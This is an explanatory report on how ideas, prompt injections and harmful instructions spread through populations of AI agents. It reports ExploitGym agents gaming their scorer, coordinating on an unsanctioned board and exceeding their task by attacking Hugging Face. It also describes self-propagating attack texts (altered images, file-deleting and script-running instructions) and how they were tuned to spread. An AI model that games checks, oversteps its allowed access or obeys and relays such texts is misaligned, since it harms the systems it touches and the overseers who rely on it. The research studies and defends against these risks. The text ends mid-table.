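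Later that July, a large group of agents influenced one another without a hostile document. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit software flaws, and intended each to work alone. Some set up an unsanctioned message board instead. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the messages for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

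Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they wanted a general method for cheating the automated scorer. One agent's discovery could help the rest, so they had good reason to share. Over the whole period, the investigators counted about 37,000 messages containing information or ideas and 19,000 containing questions or requests. About 25,000 messages were addressed to particular agents.

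Agents also delegated work to each other. During its active periods, one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Wijk and colleagues think agents may have mistaken such requests for instructions. One researcher told them that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That could explain the behavior, but the investigators didn't test this explanation.

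Some of what agents passed on was wrong. One agent noticed a pattern in the timing of two waves of forced restarts, predicted when the next would come and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the restarts didn't come then. The agent appears to have believed its own forecast, so confirming its identity would not have protected anyone who relied on the forecast.

For most of this period, the board had no way to confirm identities. On July 13, an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another, and a second agent noted that "names can be posted by anyone". Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted public keys, which let others check their signatures, and had sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. In one case, an agent seems to have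 acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The board shows that agents will act on messages from strangers on a large scale, at least when the strangers run on similar models and have the same goal. It isn't an example of an influence campaign, because the investigators don't report any messages from outsiders.

### Did the messages recruit the agents?

Similar agents may reach the same plan separately, and there is good evidence that some did. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal OpenAI model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent that founded the main message board didn't know that other agents had started a different one five hours earlier. Agents also appear to have invented personal mailboxes twice. The first mailbox got no messages, and another agent came up with the idea about five hours later. The idea then spread, and at least one agent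 clearly copied it after looking at another agent's mailbox.

The agents seem to have influenced one another's decisions to join the attack. A post on the board prompted the search for access to Hugging Face. After one agent reported a breakthrough and another posted a reproduction, hundreds switched to the attack within hours. The share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Without the posts, so many agents probably would not have had the same idea on the same morning.

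The investigators used AI agents to tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't check the tags in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
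| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter had a tag for an assignment or a division of labor, but an agent could also learn about the attack from the board and join without anyone asking it to. Its interest in the scorer could also have come partly from what it had read. Agents on the board believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, an idea they took from the ExploitGym paper and then repeated to newcomers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check. Many agents therefore shared a false belief that they could have picked up from the paper, other agents or both.

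Agents could also discourage each other. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the plan. Such restraint was rare. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, and one cited its peers' participation as one reason.

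The shared model and the impossible tasks probably made agents ready to cheat, while the messages gave them a common target and a way to attack it. How much the messages added is uncertain, because Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board. Measuring that would require comparing them with similar agents that had the same tasks but never saw another agent's message.

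## When does a message keep spreading without its author?

A message keeps spreading without its author if each agent that adopts it passes it, on average, to more than one other agent before dropping it. Epidemiologists apply the same rule to infections, and researchers have borrowed their equations to study AI agents. The simplest of these equations assume that agents meet at random.

### The growth equation

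Suppose N agents talk in pairs. In each round, a random half of them each ask a question, and each asker is randomly paired with an answerer from the other half. A message can pass only from asker to answerer. Let p(t) be the share of agents influenced by the message at the start of round t. Let β be the chance that an influenced asker passes the message to an uninfluenced answerer, and let γ be the chance of recovery, meaning that an influenced agent drops the message during a round.

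There are N/2 pairs. In a large population, an influenced asker meets an uninfluenced answerer in a share p(t)(1 − p(t)) of them, and the message gets across in a share β of those meetings. That makes N/2 × β p(t)(1 − p(t)) newly influenced agents. Dividing by N and subtracting the agents that recover gives

p(t+1) = p(t) + β p(t)(1 − p(t))/2 − γ p(t)

The factor of one half comes from the pairing rule. An influenced agent is the asker in only half of its rounds, and it can't pass anything on in the others. If messages could travel both ways, this factor would disappear.

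At the start almost nobody has the message, so 1 − p(t) is close to 1 and the equation simplifies to

p(t+1) ≈ p(t) × (1 + β/2 − γ)

The share grows only if β/2 is larger than γ, or in other words if β exceeds 2γ.

The message spreads fastest when every attempt succeeds and no agent recovers (β = 1, γ = 0). While few agents have the message, the influenced share is then multiplied by about 1.5 each round. At that rate, a message that starts with one agent in a million would reach half the population after about 32 rounds. Under the full equation it takes a round or two longer, because askers increasingly meet agents that already have the message, and it reaches 90% in round 38.

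Recovery affects how far a message spreads as well as how fast. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, the share of influenced agents at first grows by 20% per round. It levels off at 1 − 2γ/β, or two thirds of the population, when new cases only replace recoveries. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, the share shrinks by 5% per round, so 1,000 influenced agents in a million fall to about six after 100 rounds. Starting with more influenced agents only makes the message take longer to die out.

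### A million agents and one image

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) derived this equation and tested it on simulated populations of up to a million agents. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that takes images and text. Each agent had a role, a record of recent chats and an album that usually held the last ten images it had received. In each chat, the asker's software picked an image from its album with a similarity search. The asker wrote a question about the image, and the answerer's software saved a copy of the image.

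The researchers altered an image slightly so that the search would nearly always pick it and agents that processed it would output a particular harmful sentence. They put it in the album of one agent out of 256. By round 24, over 99% of the agents had produced the sentence at least once. An attacker who broke into one agent per round would have reached 24 by then.

In the largest run, the image affected nearly all of a million agents after 27 to 31 rounds. According to the paper's opening figure, this run started from a single agent, but according to its experiments section, the researchers put the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time. The growth equation fits the second account. Even with perfect transmission, an image that started with one agent would reach only about a quarter of the population by round 31, whereas one that started with 1,024 agents would pass 99% by round 25.

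Gu and colleagues' main theoretical result is that a fixed initial effort can reach N agents in a time proportional to log N. Because the number of agents reached multiplies each round, a population a thousand times larger needs only a fixed number of extra rounds. They calculate that reaching a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than reaching a million. Their formula treats growth as continuous, which makes it compound a little faster than the round-by-round equation, which gives 17.

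Several features of the simulation favoured the spread:

- The agents ran on the same model, so an image that worked on one worked on nearly all. A test with two models in equal numbers also ended with almost every agent affected, but the researchers had designed that image against both.
- Random pairing kept bringing influenced agents into contact with new ones. Real agents often deal with the same few partners, which may already have the message.
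- The software copied the image exactly, so it didn't weaken with distance from the author.

When Gu and colleagues replaced the altered image with an ordinary written instruction, the instruction didn't influence any agents. *Agent Smith* is therefore good evidence about text or images that software copies automatically, but it provides little evidence about persuasion. Unexpectedly, some weaker versions of the image kept spreading from album to album although the agents that held them stopped producing the exact harmful sentence, so a message can spread widely without having its intended effect.

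Later experiments relaxed these assumptions. In *Prompt Infection*, agents had to copy the text themselves, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* replaced random pairing with documents that people exchanged. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) still uses the original equation and its threshold as the starting point for a defence.

Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent have extended the epidemic comparison to harmful plans that agents come up with themselves. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) propose that the Hugging Face attack grew because one agent's rare deviation spread faster than other agents corrected it. In separate tests, they found that supposedly isolated agents could communicate and that an agent could continue harmful work another had begun, but they note that they did not demonstrate a self-sustaining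 cascade.

### The reproduction number

The reproduction number R, the average number of further agents that one influenced agent goes on to influence, puts the threshold in a form that doesn't depend on pairing:

R = contacts × chance of transmission per contact

In the pairing model, an agent stays influenced for 1/γ rounds on average and asks in half of them. It therefore has an average of 1/(2γ) contacts, which gives R = β/(2γ), so R is above 1 exactly when β exceeds 2γ. R was 3 in the example that levelled off at two thirds and 0.75 in the one that died out.

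To keep spreading, a message needs more than 1/β contacts per influenced agent, where β is the share of contacts that succeed. If 2% succeed, it needs more than 50. At 3.77%, OpenAI's August average for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, it would need at least 27, even if every agent that obeyed also passed the message on.

An R below 1 still extends the author's reach. Each agent that reads the original and adopts it leads to an average of R others, then R², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − R) agents including the first. If a post directly influences 200 agents, the expected total is 400 when R is 0.5 and 2,000 when R is 0.9. An R above 1 doesn't guarantee an outbreak, because the first few agents may happen to pass the message to nobody. With an R of 1.5 and purely random variation (a Poisson distribution), about 42% of chains that start from one agent die out. Starting with five agents cuts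 the chance of dying out to about 1%.

### Crowded feeds, short memories and changing words

The number of contacts depends heavily on how busy the feed is. Suppose 10,000 agents check Moltbook every four hours, and 2% of those that see a message repeat it in one post of their own. At the posting rate of late April 2026, just under 70 agents would see each post, so R would be about 1.3 and the message could keep spreading. At the rate of February 9, only two or three would see it, so R would be about 0.05 and the message would die out. Copies of a successful message also crowd the feed and push each other off the list.

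Recovery reduces contacts by shortening the time in which an agent can pass the message on. An agent that writes to three others a day makes 30 contacts if it keeps a note for ten days, but only six if it deletes the note after two. In *Agent Smith*, cutting the album from ten images to two pushed the altered image out sooner but only delayed the spread. In one version of the test, 90% of agents were producing the harmful sentence at the same time after about 23 rounds instead of 18.

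R also falls as a message runs out of new agents to influence. In the 30-assistant groups of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each assistant affected early on went on to affect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, but R later dropped below 1. The number of affected assistants grew by about one every two time steps instead of multiplying. These estimates come from only 12 runs. In the study's smaller groups, the spread was also limited because only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read carried the payload, depending on the model. In both sets of runs, the attacker's service restored the text after each hop.

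Without such help, the wording tends to change, and a retelling may drop the part that leads agents to repeat the message. Suppose R starts at 2 and each hop cuts the chance of transmission by 20%. R is then 2, 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82 in successive generations. The number of newly influenced agents rises from two to about four per generation and then shrinks, so a message can look like the start of an epidemic for several hops and still die out. Experiments on what agents repeat are needed to show how much real messages change.

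### When one source isn't enough

The epidemic model assumes that a single contact can be enough to spread a message. Sociologists call this simple contagion and contrast it with complex contagion, in which people adopt something only after several others have. In a threshold model, an agent adopts a claim once a set number of its contacts hold it.

Suppose each agent hears from ten random peers per round and holds the claim in the next round only if at least three of them do. If 2% of agents hold the claim, the chance of hearing it from at least one peer is 18%, but the chance of hearing it from at least three is below 0.1%, so the claim disappears. If 30% hold it, 62% will hold it a round later. The claim can grow by itself only after its share passes about 13%, which is called the critical mass. In the epidemic model, by contrast, a message with R above 1 can start from one agent.

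In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) gave an agent a claim it could not check about the next day's temperature in Boston, told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim, and calculated the probability that it would answer "adopt". As more peers accepted the claim, the probability followed an S-shaped curve, low at first and then rising steeply. A plausible claim needed three endorsements from experts to reach 50%, but more than nine from unreliable peers. The instructions describing the agent's character mattered even more. Agents described as credulous adopted the claim after a single peer had, as in simple contagion, while the most sceptical agents never adopted it.

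The researchers then connected 30 agents in networks with the same average number of links. Near the tipping point, claims reached an average of 67% of agents where an agent's contacts also tended to be linked to each other, and 43% where links were mostly random. In a tightly linked group, an agent is more likely to hear a claim from a second and third contact. Random links help simple contagion because they carry a message to new groups, but they make it less likely that any one agent hears the claim from enough contacts to reach its threshold.

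Banerjee and Moghaddas also added agents that never gave up the claim, then gradually released them from that commitment. Once the whole population believed the claim, it kept believing it even with no committed agents left. Removing the original promoters may therefore come too late for the population to recover. But the main model, Qwen2.5-3B, is very small, and the agents received a count of endorsements instead of reading arguments. An agent that could look up a forecast might behave differently.

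### Conventions and committed minorities

A convention, such as a shared name for something, gives agents a stronger reason to copy each other because they benefit from matching. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with the naming game. In each game of the main version, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five games, and their instructions didn't mention a wider population.

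Populations on all four models settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for every model except the oldest, Llama 2. They also favoured certain letters in ways that tests of individual agents didn't predict. When there were only two letters to choose from, agents with no history showed no significant preference, but different populations tended to settle on the same letter.

The researchers then took a population that had settled on one letter and added a committed minority, agents that always chose the other. The share needed to flip the rest ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. Populations gave up their less favoured letter more easily, and Llama 3.1 agents abandoned that letter without any committed minority. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite thresholds of 25% from experiments with people and 10% to 40% from theory.

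Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, questioned whether the agreement had emerged from the agents' interactions. They showed the game's rules to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best strategy, and many predicted that everyone would converge. The models might therefore have been reproducing research from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's code narrowed an agent's options after a match, which made agreement more likely.

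In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that the narrowing rule is a standard part of the game. When the researchers asked models who they were playing against, the models always described a single opponent. Pairs that stuck to their first success would settle on different letters and prevent general agreement. A memorised script would also not explain why a committed minority could overturn an agreement that already worked.

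The reply is convincing on that last point, but it doesn't rule out a simpler effect of training. An agent that has learned to match its recent partners will switch when enough of them use the other letter. The origin of that habit doesn't matter to an attacker, but it limits what we can learn from the game about agents that gain nothing by agreeing.

The critical mass also depends on who talks to whom. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) ran a two-word version with up to 100,000 simulated agents. Running the models for every game would have cost too much, so they used probabilities from an earlier study, which had recorded how four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, respond to every possible memory of five games.

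In a network of 10,000 agents where a few had far more links than the rest, the median critical mass, or share of committed agents needed to overturn the favoured word, was 3% if those agents held the best-connected positions. It was 16% if they held random positions and 35% if they held the least connected ones. Most models were also easier to flip on networks than when every agent could meet every other. With Phi-4, the median critical mass fell from 29% to 13% when each agent had only four contacts, though with Llama 3.1 it rose from 24% to 31%. Passaro and colleagues conclude that tests with random mixing can overstate how robust a population is. The committed agents in these simulations only have to keep using one word, without injecting anything or breaking any rule.

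### Instructions, rumours and norms

The epidemic model suits an instruction, such as a hidden command to forward an email, because an agent that obeys it needs to read it only once. Hearing that other agents have obeyed does little to make it more likely to obey. The message's author has to find wording that agents will obey and that survives copying. Defenders can try to bring R, the average number of agents each affected agent passes the message on to successfully, below 1.

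A norm fits the critical-mass model because agents gain from doing what others do. If most agents on a project name their files one way, a single request to change is easy to ignore. An author who wants to replace the norm needs many persistent agents or a few in central positions. Once the new norm takes hold, the author can stop promoting it because the population will maintain it.

An agent may believe a plausible rumour about a printing firm after hearing it from one source, but need several sources before it believes that the firm has burned down twice in a week. Extra accounts help the author spread an implausible rumour like this, because one person can pose as all of the sources. On Moltbook, one owner can have many accounts, so three accounts that agree may represent a single opinion.

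## What makes agents adopt and repeat an idea?

Experiments with persuasive messages show that β, the chance that one agent passes a message to another, varies with the model, the file in which an agent keeps the idea, and how busy the agent is. It also seems to depend on whether the message contains a request for action or only a claim to believe. The equations for spread don't capture this variation because they use a fixed β.

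### Opinions, notes and actions

An agent can say it agrees with an idea, write the idea in its memory, or act on it. Researchers differ on which of these they count as adoption, so the adoption rates they report aren't directly comparable.

| Experiment | An agent has adopted an idea if |
|---|---|
| *Mind Viruses*, programming team | its final memory file clearly argues for the idea |
| *Mind Viruses*, chain of meetings | its files contain the idea and would probably lead it to pass the idea on |
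| *Belief Cascades* | its answer to a fixed question moves by at least a tenth of the scale |
| *False Belief Dissemination* | it answers "accept" when asked about the claim |

These measures can give different results for the same agent. In one of the programming-team tests, agents running DeepSeek V3.2 saved no notes about the idea, apparently because the model was less capable, so they counted as unconverted even if the idea had influenced their work. In the chain of meetings, some agents saved an instruction to run an installation script but inspected the script first, so fewer agents followed the instruction exactly.

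Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried judging whole transcripts and questioning agents afterwards, but found both methods noisy. They chose memory files because an agent uses them partly as private notes, which are more likely to reflect its actual goals.

### Six agents on one programming project

In *Mind Viruses*, six programming agents had 30 turns each, and one of them started with a planted idea. At the end, the software told the other five that it was about to erase their context and gave them one more turn to record what was important to them. Another language model scored their notes from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption.

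The researchers tested two ideas they considered harmless, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems. They also tested two harmful ones, the dominance of AI over humans and of one country over the rest. A language model, Kimi K2.5, revised the texts over several generations, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best.

The harmless ideas spread among agents on nearly every model. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

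Agents that adopted an idea often changed what they worked on. In one run, a team of Haiku agents wrote software for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because it had no email. In runs about AI supremacy, Gemini agents wrote manifestos and scripts that would keep the idea in the shared files. They also discussed converting or "purging" teammates that hadn't joined, and some of these discussions were between agents that had started without the idea. Seriously harmful actions were rare. Agents went as far as sending a command to the cloud service that hosted them in only one of 20 trials.

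Much of this spread came directly from the first agent, which kept messaging the others, so it resembles a broadcast more than a chain. That helps explain why ideas seldom got far when the first agent could reach only one teammate. The researchers had also selected the texts using teams where the first agent could message everyone, so texts that could survive being passed from agent to agent had no advantage.

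### A chain of meetings between strangers

To test longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs, with ten turns each. The agents ran on separate simulated computers, and the software wiped their context after each meeting, so an idea could persist only in their files. The setup imitated OpenClaw, with an empty memory file and an instruction file containing OpenClaw's default text. Agents that adopted the idea then met new agents. The share of agents converted at each hop is an estimate of β.

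Some texts in this experiment asked for actions instead of beliefs. There were four such actions:

- saving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency
- secretly marking the files in programming projects
- deleting files from a user's home folder
- running an installation script from an unknown source

All four texts spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After a small drop at the second hop, the average rate stayed about level. The texts presented each action as useful, and agents that accepted this were also more willing to pass the text on. A fifth text, meant to make agents reveal secrets, never spread on Haiku and had only some success on Gemini.

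The results depended heavily on where an agent kept the text.

| Location of the idea | Share of later carriers | Passed on | Failed because of the carrier | Failed because of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file of the first agent, placed there by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Instruction file of a later agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file of a later agent | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

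A later agent with the idea in its instruction file passed it on in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% if the idea was in another file. Most of this gap arose before the other agent had anything to refuse, because only the instruction file loads automatically, and the agent carrying the idea in another file often missed or dismissed the text about spreading it. Excluding meetings that failed because of the agent carrying the idea, the success rates were much closer, at 71% for the instruction file and 55% for other files. At the overall rates, an agent has to meet about two others to pass the idea on once, on average, if it is in the instruction file, and about six if it is in another file.

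The agents chose where to save the text, so those that used another file may have been less persuaded from the start. In that case, the table overstates the effect of the file itself.

More capable models weren't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers put the text in its instruction file. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. The researchers also tried to develop texts that would work on Sonnet specifically, but failed even when the requested actions were harmless. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its instruction file was nearly empty. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the programming team, was about as susceptible to the action texts as Haiku.

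The researchers developed their texts on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so the tests may understate how susceptible other models are to texts tailored to those models. All four have ties to Anthropic, which makes Haiku and Sonnet, but they report Haiku's failures as well as Sonnet's resistance.

Ideas could also spread more easily in the chain than among many deployed agents. The agents started with little to do, already connected to a stranger they could talk to for several turns. They could also edit their own system prompt through the instruction file, which some real agents can't do.

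### How ideas change as agents retell them

Beliefs were harder to preserve than instructions to act. The researchers first reused texts they had developed on the programming team. Those about AI supremacy and German dominance failed to convert even the first stranger, and the one about whales lasted only a few hops. Three others survived ten hops, but by then agents' answers to test questions showed little of the original belief.

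New texts, developed on the chain itself, did better. Some beliefs lasted ten hops mostly intact, while others turned into something else. A text about American dominance became a concern for the stability of the Linux systems the agents ran on. An appeal for AI rights kept its message that agents should take each other seriously but lost its position on rights.

Papadopoulos and colleagues identify two reasons agents adopt and repeat an idea. Agents often kept OpenClaw's default instructions and added the idea to them, so it blended in with the defaults. Agents also retold the idea in their own words and, in doing so, tended to make it more acceptable to themselves.

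The share of agents converted didn't fall as the belief faded. The instruction to pass something on survived while the payload changed, as with some of the altered images in *Agent Smith*. Counting only how many agents repeated something would therefore overestimate the campaign's effect.

The texts that kept their content best included a request for agents to copy them word for word. Exact copying protects a message from gradual change, but it also makes the message easier to recognise.

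Even these texts sometimes changed. In a longer test, the researchers ran all four action texts for 20 hops, with 20 meetings per hop. Two accumulated changes, while most surviving copies of the other two matched the original. When the researchers tested the surviving variants in 50 meetings each, some spread better than the text they came from. Successful changes included softer wording and a growing list of agents that had already passed the text on.

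This is an early sign that messages could adapt without an author, but the evidence is thin. With 50 meetings and a success rate near one half, chance alone typically moves the result by about seven percentage points. The researchers also deleted every file except the instruction file between hops, which made copying more faithful than usual.

### Why the texts sound mystical

Many of the texts, especially those about beliefs, refer to resonance, echoes, consciousness and the survival of memory. Most of this language seems to come from the model that wrote the texts, rather than from its power to persuade agents. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 99% of the texts that had spread well, and in 96% of new ones that Kimi K2.5 wrote without any selection. When the prompt contained no hints of these themes, they still appeared in 53% of the new texts.

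The language may help ideas spread a little. When a model rewrote the texts without these themes, harmful beliefs generally spread less well, while the drop was smaller for harmless ones. One text, about American dominance, spread better after the rewrite. Removing the themes made little difference on average for the action texts.

The researchers also found a pattern of activity associated with the mystical themes inside two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-32B. When they strengthened this pattern, agents contacted others more often. But the mystical texts may have contained stronger appeals to spread the idea, and the pattern could reflect those appeals instead.

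### Idle agents, busy agents and one paragraph of warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues then varied the circumstances in which agents met, and found that agents were most susceptible when they had no task and an instruction file containing only a statement that their character was not yet defined. A detailed character, such as a pirate or a Zen master, didn't protect agents from the action texts. Describing the meeting as part of a social network for agents made them more suspicious and reduced the spread considerably.

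Programming tasks also reduced the idea's spread, mainly by distracting agents that already had it. Such an agent would wake, find its unfinished project and not mention the idea to its partner. This protection depends on the agent having work to do. An OpenClaw agent that wakes on its heartbeat with nothing pending is more like the idle agents in the experiment.

A single paragraph at the end of the default instruction file gave the strongest protection. It warned that some agents carried ideas designed to spread themselves, and told the agent not to comply with anyone who asked it to do something and pass the request on. With this warning, the action texts almost completely stopped spreading. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded its partner to remove the text from the partner's instruction file.

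The researchers then tried to develop texts that would get past the warning. They tested more than 150 on Haiku over 15 generations, and none spread beyond one hop. The best one converted the first agent about 5% of the time. Occasionally an agent agreed to carry out the action but refused to pass the text on.

The warning probably works so well because it describes the clear request to be passed on, without which these texts soon die out. Attacks that make no open request might still succeed, including subliminal learning and jailbreaks that make a model ignore its system prompt. The researchers also ran the adaptive test on only one model, with a search method they describe as unoptimised. They still judge that defenders currently have a large advantage, because defenders could respond to a new attack with a small change to the warning.

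### Failed attempts to spread ideas by post

The chain experiments put two agents in direct contact, but ideas on Moltbook have to spread through posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this kind of spread on a local copy of Moltbook, which they filled with posts by six agents running on Claude and Gemini models. A new agent read the feed, with the persuasive text as the latest post. If it saved the idea in its files, the software wiped the agent's context and moved the site's clock forward by two hours. The agent could then write a post, which became the text for the next reader.

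The researchers tried extensively to develop posts that would keep spreading, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some posts converted the first reader, but none led to a second conversion, even when the agents' instruction files were nearly empty and the requested action was harmless. Agents distrusted social media posts more than direct messages. When a converted agent did write about the idea, it mixed in themes from other posts, and the diluted post didn't persuade the next reader.

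They had partial success only by adding ordinary malicious code. They changed an installation script so that running it replaced the agent's instruction file with one that carried the idea. An agent then only had to run the script, without having to copy anything accurately. This version completed one hop about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% of the time on GPT-5.4, and it failed on Haiku. The researchers didn't test whether it would continue over several hops.

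The simulation helped the message spread by showing the post to every new reader, whereas on the real Moltbook most posts disappear from the feed before most agents check it. But the simulated site's small size may have hindered the message, because an agent that recognised the same few names might have seen little point in posting. The researchers think spreading an idea on the real Moltbook would be harder still.

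Their search of real Moltbook posts supports this. They started with 1.4 million posts published up to March 18, 2026, and removed those about the mbc-20 token scheme, which left about 700,000. A keyword search narrowed these to about 35,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of them, by some 400 authors, as attempts to start a self-spreading idea. The researchers then looked for other posts that shared links, phrases or meaning with these.

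They found several attempts to get agents to repeat an idea, but none was very successful. The most prominent asked agents to post in a particular submolt and to repeat the invitation. Seven accounts that posted at the same regular intervals wrote most of the messages. Some other agents did as asked, but they stopped posting soon after the seven accounts did, so the idea seems to have spread at most to agents that read those accounts' messages directly.

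Crustafarianism, an invented religion that agents discussed on Moltbook, was a partial exception. Posts about it continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down. It came with an installation command that replaced an agent's instruction file, but other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts containing that command. The religion had also become popular among people online, so some of the later posts may have come from owners who liked the joke.

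The search could have missed self-spreading messages that worked less openly, because its keywords were chosen to find open requests to repeat something or change an instruction file, and public posts don't show what agents save in memory. But the result agrees with the simulation. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an author on Moltbook has little need for a self-spreading message. Any post can reach any agent, so it may be easier to flood the site with automated posts. They expect self-spreading messages to be more useful against agents that an outsider can't contact directly, such as those deep inside a company.

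### One persuader or two

*Belief Cascades* studied how agents' opinions change when they are not asked to copy text or change files. It ran every combination of 55 policy statements, five networks, four models and two setups twice, for a total of 4,400 runs. In one setup, a single agent argued for the statement for ten rounds. In the other, a second agent argued against it.

The table shows the share of agents whose stance, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved at least 0.1 toward the statement. The dense network had 65% of all possible links, while the four sparser ones had 10% to 26%.

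| Model | One persuader, sparser networks | One persuader, dense network | Two persuaders, sparser networks | Two persuaders, dense network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 22% | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 37% | 54% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 31% | 37% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 52% | 55% | 68% |

Agents' views shifted less in the dense network than in sparser ones when there was one persuader, but more when there were two. The researchers suggest that conversation among well-connected agents weakens a lone persuader's influence but reinforces whichever side takes the lead when two compete. However, they tested only one dense network, so they can't tell whether its density or another of its features caused the difference.

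The agents' starting stances could also explain the results with one persuader. Each agent was assigned a starting stance between 0.1 and 0.9, with higher numbers for agents closer to the persuader in the network. In the dense network, nearly all agents started out agreeing with the statement, so they had less room to move further toward agreement.

The persona's description of this number could also make an agent's opinion appear to change when it hadn't. An agent assigned 0.2 was told that it had no strong opinion. If it then chose the neutral answer to the researchers' question, it scored 0.5, an apparent rise of 0.3 without reading any arguments. In the runs with one persuader, any agent that answered exactly as its persona described would score at least 0.1 above its assigned number. The paper also mentions a measurement before the first round. Using that as the starting point would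 avoid this problem, but the paper doesn't make clear which of the two numbers the shares are based on.

The experiment did not include a run without a persuader. Such a run would settle much of this, because it would show how far agents drift when they only talk to each other. The closest comparison is a baseline in which the researchers asked each model for its opinion without a persona, a feed or other agents.

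The effect of each additional post is also hard to detect with one persuader. Across all four models and every statistical adjustment, one more exposure was associated with a change of less than 0.001, sometimes toward the persuader and sometimes away from it. At that rate, 50 exposures would move an agent by less than 0.05. Agents may have moved for other reasons, or they may all have read so many of the persuader's posts that a few more made no difference.

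The best evidence that messages caused some of the change comes from a small additional test of 32 runs with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It kept the network and the agents the same and reversed only the position taken in the opening post. With two persuaders, GPT-4o's average change went from +0.04 to −0.09 and GPT-4.1's from +0.09 to −0.14. With one persuader, GPT-4.1 also reversed direction, but GPT-4o still moved very slightly toward the original statement.

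Two persuaders also made opinions less stable. About 58% of GPT-4o agents started near neutral and then swung back and forth, roughly three times the share with one persuader. Measuring opinions only at the end of a run would miss most of that movement.

In these runs, each additional post that an agent read directly from the statement's opponent was associated with a shift of 0.004 to 0.007 toward the opponent's side. On three of the models, the shift was much smaller when another agent had relayed the post, between 0.0004 and 0.002. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct and relayed posts had about the same effect, at 0.005 each.

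The relayed effect is less certain because it disappeared in one of the four statistical analyses, while the direct effect held in all of them. The software also didn't assign exposures at random, so an agent that was already changing its mind could have changed its own feed by following or replying to others.

Agents' own messages showed little of this. By the second or third round, 94% of their messages used a persuasion technique that a persuader had already used, such as an appeal to what others think. Yet outright reversals were rare, and only 0.11% of messages announced a firmer view. Reading the persuaders' plans would not have helped much either, since 27% of the techniques they planned never appeared in their messages.

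Existing opinions also limit how far a persuader can move these models, which date from 2024 and 2025. Cultural norms were the only topic on which both GPT models leaned toward disagreement beforehand, and on that topic a lone persuader couldn't raise the average opinion above neutral.

### False claims that outlast their author

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, the October 2026 study of agents that share a searchable web, tested 540 invented claims that ranged from highly plausible to impossible. Each claim placed something in a category, such as a product in a product line.

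In the main experiments, one agent promoted the claim and five honest agents judged it over ten rounds. In each round, an honest agent searched the simulated web and read the top three results along with its neighbours' messages and its own memory. It then answered "accept", "reject" or "uncertain" and explained its view to its neighbours. If it accepted the claim, it also published a supporting article.

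The table compares these results with those from a test in which the models saw only the claim. It covers seven of the ten models, and its last-round figures are averages over three network shapes.

| Model | Accepted the claim when shown nothing else | Accepted it after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
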